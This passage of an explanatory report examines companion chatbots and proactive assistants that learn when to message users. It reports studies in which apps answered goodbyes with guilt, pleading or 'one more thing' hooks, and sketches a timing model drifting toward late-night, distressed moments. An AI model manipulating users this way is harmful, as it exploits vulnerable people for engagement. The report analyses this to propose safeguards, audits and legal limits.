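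The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 farewells for each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human user took part in this step. Two coders checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints at a secret the user would miss, or a refusal to let the user go.

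De Freitas and colleagues found it in 37.4% of answers from five of the apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and was the only one that sold no premium extras. They take this as evidence that a company's aims shape its chatbot. One contrasting app is weak evidence, and the source of revenue doesn't explain the differences among the other five very well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry ads, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest.

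De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered in one of six ways, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

| Answer to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
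|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands a reply | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative answer kept people longer than a neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large because few people wrote anything after a neutral one. The most effective answer added less than a minute and a half. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

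Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other answers. People didn't stay because they were enjoying the conversation. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had carried on. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. These users would have counted as highly engaged even though they were trying to leave.

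The last column bears on the argument that companies will hold back because annoyed users leave. The argument holds for a chatbot that begs or grabs the user's arm, but not for the most effective tactic. People rated that tactic as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, yet it made them no more inclined to quit. However, they were rating an imaginary app, and real users might tire of hearing "one more thing" repeatedly.

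This is still some way from a learned timing model. In the farewell study, the user creates the moment by saying goodbye, and the app only has to recognize it. The apps' replies also appeared after four exchanges with fresh accounts or new conversations, so De Freitas and colleagues regard them as default behaviour. The apps hadn't learned that a particular person was easy to keep talking. The study also doesn't establish where the behaviour came from. The companies might have instructed the apps to do this, trained them on engagement, or built them on language models that had picked up clingy dialogue from fiction.

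The result does show how easily a system could learn such a tactic if a company rewarded it. With effects as large as those in the experiment, about ten goodbyes per version would usually be enough to distinguish the effect of "one more thing" from that of a neutral farewell. The trial of susceptible moments sketched earlier would need thousands of messages. Learning what to say at a moment the user announces is far easier than learning which hour of the night makes someone weak. A company that rewards engagement would therefore probably see manipulative wording before manipulative timing.

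### Two earlier cases

Companies were interested in users' emotional moments before chatbots could message them. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, photos and interactions when young people, some as young as 14, felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless", and when they needed "a confidence boost".

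Facebook called the article misleading. It said that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It also conceded that the research hadn't gone through its usual review. The document is therefore good evidence that staff saw commercial interest in such moments, but it does little to show that any advertiser reached a teenager during one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Facebook had helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low. Meta said her account was false.

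In the other case, the English High Court ruled in January 2025 for a recovering gambling addict, known in the judgment as RTM, against Sky Betting and Gaming, an online bookmaker. The company had collected data about him through cookies, built a profile from his betting and sent him personalized marketing. He had nominally agreed to this, but the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that his gambling problem had impaired his choices so much that his consent didn't meet the legal standard. Without valid consent, the use of cookies and the marketing were unlawful, and so was the profiling, because it served the marketing.

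The ruling rested on the quality of his consent, not on a finding that the bookmaker had set out to reach him when his cravings were strongest. The UK's data-protection regulator investigated the company and reported in 2024 that it found no evidence of deliberate misuse of data to target vulnerable gamblers, although it reprimanded the company over advertising cookies. The High Court's decision was also open to appeal, and a higher court could disagree about consent without changing the evidence of how the profiling worked.

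That evidence makes the case more relevant to learned timing than the Facebook document is. Unlike the protective gambling apps, a bookmaker's marketing system can respond to a strong urge to bet without detecting it, because heavy betting looks like the behaviour of a valuable customer. Similarly, the company could record each of RTM's clicks as agreement or interest, but the court saw them partly as symptoms of his addiction.

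## Which safeguards could keep a timing model helpful

A system that counts every click as interest will learn to favour people who can't stop clicking. The most direct remedy is to change what it counts. A company can also block the model from sending messages at certain moments, let users overrule it, or check afterwards which moments it picked. There is little direct evidence on how well these safeguards work for learned timing. Ally+, HeartSteps and LowSalt4Life 2 rewarded replies, steps and visits to the app, but none rewarded endorsement.

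### Rewarding endorsement and charging for each message

A better reward could be quite simple:

value of a message = chance that the user later endorses it − charge

An endorsed message scores 1, any other message scores 0, and the charge is subtracted for every message sent. The system sends a message only if its expected score is above zero, which means the chance of endorsement must be higher than the charge. A user who would accept six unwelcome messages for one good one would want a charge of one in seven, or about 0.14.

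The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which messages at 1 a.m. brought more replies than daytime ones but fewer endorsements.

| Reward | Value by day | Value at 1 a.m. | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, no charge | 0.28 | 0.42 | Writes at both times, prefers the night |
| Replies, charge of 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | Writes at both times, prefers the night |
| Endorsement, no charge | 0.22 | 0.13 | Writes at both times, prefers the day |
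| Endorsement, charge of 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.01 | Writes only by day |

A charge on its own leaves the model's preference for the night intact. Endorsement on its own corrects the preference, but the model never has a reason to stay silent. A fixed charge also works from the first message, whereas HeartSteps had to learn its burden term and reacted late. (The example counts only messages that people answered. A real system should also ask about messages they read and left, because the ex-smoker may have done the exercise and gone to sleep.)

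Endorsement ratings are much harder to collect than replies. A model needs about 230 ratings for each time of day to reliably distinguish the example's endorsement rates of 22.4% by day and 12.6% at night. A user who rates one message a week would take nearly nine years to supply them, so a personal model can't learn timing from endorsement alone. A thousand such users would supply enough in half a week, but the pooled average may be wrong for the few who differ. A company could use pooled ratings to rule out some moments and a personal model to choose among the rest, which would limit the damage from training the personal model on replies.

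Ratings can also come too early. Someone may be content with a year's subscription the morning after buying it but regret it when the second bill arrives. Refund requests and cancellations over the next few months are also a useful signal for purchases, and they take no extra effort from the user.

Missing ratings create a bias that is harder to fix. Suppose 100 people get a message at night, and 30 are glad of it and 70 are not. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second answer the rating question, the company gets 18 favourable and 14 unfavourable ratings, and concludes that 56% of people endorsed the messages when only 30% did. Counting every missing rating as a "no" gives 18%, which is too low but errs on the safe side. Counting them this way also tilts the model towards people who like answering questions. The company could get a better estimate by following up a small random sample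 of those who didn't answer.

An assistant that chats with the user between the message and the rating could raise its score by being charming, much as the chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings did. The rating question should therefore appear on a plain screen outside the conversation, at a time the model doesn't choose.

A measure of progress towards the user's stated goal, such as a step count, is harder to inflate with flattery. For the ex-smoker, the reward could be days without a cigarette. But nagging may help her abstain and still be unwelcome, and this measure gives only one data point a day. The two measures fail in different ways, so a company can be more confident about moments that score well on both.

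### Limits the model can't learn its way around

Some failures are easier to prevent with a fixed rule than through training. For example, restricting messages to set hours stops the model from sending them in the middle of the night. If the model has learned that later messages work better, though, it will bunch them just before the cut-off, so the company should monitor how many go out in the last permitted half hour. The permitted hours should be based on each user's sleep schedule, because the same hours for everyone would protect a night-shift nurse at the wrong time. This rule doesn't protect users who are susceptible during the permitted hours.

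A ban on commercial content while someone seems distressed lets the assistant write at those times but not sell anything, so a model rewarded for sales has less reason to seek out those moments. This works only if the company doesn't credit the messages with later purchases. Otherwise the model could learn that sending a kind message when someone is lonely leads to a subscription the next day.

The ban also depends on a detector, which will miss some people. Suppose 15 of every 100 moments are bad ones, and the detector flags nine of them, along with 17 of the 85 good ones. That leaves 74 moments open to sales messages, of which six, or 8%, are bad. But if distressed people buy more, a model that picks the ten moments most likely to lead to a sale could pick all six, and 60% of its offers would then reach people at a bad time. Without the ban, all ten could be bad, so the ban still helps,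 but much less than one would expect from the 8%. The filter in the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues had a similar weakness.

A company could avoid the problem by keeping sales out of every message the user didn't request. Price alerts that people set up themselves could continue. This rule needs no detector or mood data, but it costs the company more, so it is the safeguard companies are least likely to adopt voluntarily.

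Freezing the timing model prevents it from updating between reviews. The company trains a candidate model on recent data, reviews it, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until the next review, perhaps three months later. Every change to the rule for choosing moments therefore has a date and a person who approved it. If the assistant also keeps notes about each user, the company has to freeze or exclude the ones that affect timing.

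However, freezing the model only slows the feedback loop. Each candidate trains on responses to messages that its predecessor sent, mostly at moments the predecessor favoured. A quarterly review that checked only whether replies had increased would keep approving the drift. Nobody can review a million personal models one by one either, so the personal part should consist of a few settings that a person can read, such as a preferred hour. The HeartSteps team takes a partly similar approach. It redesigns the system between trials, but its algorithm keeps updating during each one.

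### Detecting distress in order to avoid it

A company that wants to leave distressed users alone has to find out who is distressed, which means collecting or inferring some of the most sensitive facts about a person. The company could use the resulting score to time advertisements as easily as to suppress them.

Refusing to collect mood data doesn't solve this, because phone use can still act as a proxy for mood. Suppose again that 15% of moments are bad, and that repeatedly unlocking the phone at 1 a.m. occurs in half of the bad moments and 5% of the others. A moment with that pattern then has a 64% chance of being bad. A model that favoured the pattern would mostly reach people at bad times, and the company couldn't detect this without mood data.

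The company could also delete the proxies. But the Ally+ models used lock state and time of day among their signals, so a model without them would have less to learn from. That loss may be acceptable for an app whose users have already chosen the hours when it can message them.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 US laws require operators of companion chatbots to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer them to crisis services. Several laws also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders. These operators will therefore have some kind of distress detector, and it matters for timing which other systems receive its output. The duty concerns what users express, so it would do little for someone who lies awake without typing anything.

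The most promising safeguard is to keep measurements of distress away from the timing model. The crisis detector could trigger a referral and block sales messages, while its output stayed out of the timing model's inputs and training data. To check the timing model, the company could ask a sample of volunteers how they felt when messages arrived, and let only auditors read the answers. The audit could then show whether the model tended to pick bad moments, without giving it data that would help it find them. However, volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, and the safeguard works only while the company keeps the data separate.

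### Chosen hours, stated reasons and asking first

The simplest way to learn whether someone is receptive to a suggestion is to ask. Brill, Vinay and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot coach in Switzerland that asked every afternoon for two weeks. The 15 participants were older adults affected by cognitive decline, with an average age of 70. They chose 1, 2 or 3 p.m. for the coach's first question and 7, 8 or 9 p.m. for its evening check.

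Over the two weeks, the coach asked 210 times whether people had already done the day's activity, such as eating four kinds of fruit and vegetables or calling a friend.

| Step | Number of occasions |
|---|---|
| The coach asked | 210 |
| The person answered | 170 |
| The person hadn't yet done the activity | 57 |
| The person felt able and willing to do it later | 44 |
| The person reported by evening that they had done it | 40 |

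The coach therefore made a suggestion about one time in five. Without the questions, it would have sent 210 suggestions, more than half of them to people who had already done the activity. The answers people gave in advance didn't always match what they later reported. On one day, four people reported doing the activity, although only three had said they would.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the 40 might have done the activity without any suggestion. It also relied on people's own reports. One participant liked that "there were no accusations" when something was left undone. Others missed notifications or would have preferred mornings, which the coach didn't offer. Participants rated their control over the conversation 5.3 out of 7 on average, but their answers varied so much that this wasn't significantly different from neutral.

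This coach followed fixed rules and did not learn from people's answers. If a company rewarded a timing model for every "yes" to its opening question, the model would learn when people say yes, including when they are too tired to say no. The answer should decide whether a message goes out, but it should not count toward the model's reward. The question also has to make clear what will follow, as in "May I show you an offer?", which is easier to turn down than an offer that comes after a vaguer question. Asking "Do you have a minute?" before an offer does not protect people, because someone who has just said yes may find the offer harder to refuse.

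If an assistant states why it chose a particular time to write, the user can correct the model. The assistant might add "I'm writing at 9 p.m. because you usually answer then", and the user could reply that they would rather have the evening to themselves. The stated reason has to come from the signals that drove the decision. If a language model composes it afterwards, it may only sound considerate, like the benevolent explanations that chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulation gave for harmful advice. The company should check for reasons such as "you rarely refuse at this hour" before users see them.

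### An audit that uses random times

To check whether its model had drifted, which none of these safeguards would reveal, a company could send 5% of messages at random moments within the user's permitted hours. The next day, the system would ask the same questions about those messages as about the ones the model had timed. At two messages a day, a user would get a randomly timed one about every ten days.

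This follows the logic of the micro-randomized trial, which can randomize each person hundreds or thousands of times, according to the University of Michigan group. As in those trials, the company should choose its measures in advance, because otherwise it could always find one that had improved.

The table shows invented results that would reveal drift. The figures for random times are the same in January and June.

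| Measure | Random times | Model in January | Model in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within ten minutes | 28% | 36% | 42% |
| Endorsed the next day | 60% | 64% | 48% |
| Regretted the next day | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Sent after 9 p.m. | 14% | 15% | 38% |
| Sent while the person felt distressed | 15% | 13% | 27% |

June is the model's best month for replies, but people now endorse its messages less often than randomly timed ones, and more of the model's messages arrive late in the evening and at bad moments. The randomly timed messages did as well as before, so neither worse content nor general fatigue with the app can easily explain the change.

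If endorsement fell equally for messages sent at random times, people would probably be tiring of the messages themselves. If the model reached more people in distress and they endorsed its messages more often, it might have found people who wanted help, which is what a JITAI is supposed to do. A rise in the distress figure alone therefore doesn't show that a health app is exploiting people, though it would be worrying in a shopping app.

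Users' habits could also have changed between January and June. To check this, the company could run the January model on June's signals and record when it would have messaged users, without sending any extra messages. If the January model would also have moved to late evenings, the shift came from users' behaviour, but if it would have kept to its old hours, the shift came from updating the model.

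An audit needs about 200 rated messages sent at random times to detect a fall in endorsement from 60% to 50%. If 5% of messages are sent at random times and people rate a quarter of those, the company has to send about 16,000 messages in all, which a service with 10,000 users does in a day. Detecting the same fall among a susceptible 2% of users takes about 800,000 messages, less than a day's worth for a service with a million users. The obstacle is identifying those users. The audit could start with the people whose message timing has moved furthest from the random pattern and check whether they endorse fewer of their messages.

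The random messages also weaken the feedback loop, because they supply fresh data from hours the model has stopped using. HeartSteps got the same benefit by keeping the probability of sending at 10% or higher. But the audit only compares send times, so it would miss a message that is manipulative at any hour, since that message would harm both groups. No company appears to have published an audit like this for a proactive assistant, and a company whose revenue depends on replies has little reason to do so unless someone requires it.

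### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that could apply to a timing model. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

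The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans, a harmful effect is enough even if nobody intended it. A company therefore couldn't excuse drift by saying that no one chose the new moments. It might have a defence if the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it, so auditing its model and acting on the results would strengthen its position.

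Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness, and under the guidelines that ban does not cover unlisted vulnerabilities. An assistant that aimed costly offers at isolated older people could still breach it, because age is listed. For a lonely 35-year-old man, the relevant ban is Article 5(1)(a), which can cover other vulnerabilities. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and a lonely evening could well count as a situational factor.

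The harder condition to meet is significant harm. Gambling debts might qualify, but regret over buying a coat hardly would. The guidelines also list the harm's cumulative effect, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected, as factors, so a long series of small losses could count. Detecting someone's mood is not enough to trigger the ban. The guidelines give the the acceptable example of a music service that recognizes users' moods and picks matching songs, while avoiding too much depressive material. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion", which leaves room for ordinary advertising.

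The fairness principle in data-protection law has no such threshold. It forbids using personal data in ways that are unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably detrimental to the person. A user who shared her location for weather reports might reasonably object if it were used to help time a sales pitch. The English judgment on the recovering gambler was also based on data protection and consent.

The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, and its stated targets include online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the law would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

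The proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer than the AI Act to covering temporary vulnerability. The current directive links vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity. The new test would add any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A bereavement or a bad breakup would probably be grave enough to qualify, but an ordinary lonely Sunday might not, even though it may be enough for a timing model to exploit.

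Sibony and colleagues also point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion's message that only keeps someone talking could therefore be an unfair practice, even if the companion sells nothing in the conversation.

The advertising rules are narrower. They would ban targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data such as health, which could cover a score for cravings or depression. Battery level and the hour of the night would be much harder to classify as sensitive data, even if they revealed the same conditions. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the advertising article.

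A separate ban on harmful personalized prices protects vulnerable consumers only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process extra data to find out. This spares people some surveillance, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning who is vulnerable.

The proposal mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. According to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, the leaked draft covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong a conversation. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design,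 58% preferred to opt in.

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. The worry is fairly serious for learned timing, because the tired people a setting would protect at 1 a.m. are the least likely to look for it.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the others take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter rules for children. All 12 laws require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, but the limits on emotional manipulation and engagement tactics mostly protect minors.

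| State | Whom the rule protects | Rule closest to proactive messages | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Operators must take reasonable measures against prompting users to return for companionship | 2027 |
| California | Children, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | Push notifications and lasting memory are off by default | July 2027 |
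| Oregon | Minors | A chatbot may not simulate distress when the user wants to leave | 2027 |
| New York | Under-18s | Operators may not offer a dozen "unsafe" companion features | January 2027 |

Washington's rule is the most relevant. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* lists "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" among the techniques it considers manipulative, and the law firm Hunton gives much the same wording for the law as enacted. The rule could well cover a companion that greeted a 15-year-old who had gone quiet, as Miru greets its users after a silence. It concerns messages that start or prolong an emotional relationship, so it probably would not cover a homework reminder. Oregon's rule, which Morgan Lewis (2026) describes, targets the kind of pressure to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users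 say goodbye.

California's Adam's Law may have the widest reach. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law applies to any chatbot able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which is likely to include some general-purpose assistants. Turning off notifications prevents a timing model from sending any, and turning off memory removes much of what it could learn from. Operators that admit children must also assess risks before release and undergo independent audits. Those audits would be a good place to compare the model's chosen times with random ones, although nothing in Eichen and Leong's account suggests that the law requires this.

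New York's new law against "unsafe" chatbot behavior covers only users under 18. The attorney general can sue over violations, and penalties could include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

These rules on timing would do little for the woman who gave up smoking last week, because she is an adult. States can still use their general consumer laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and that the company had deceived adults.
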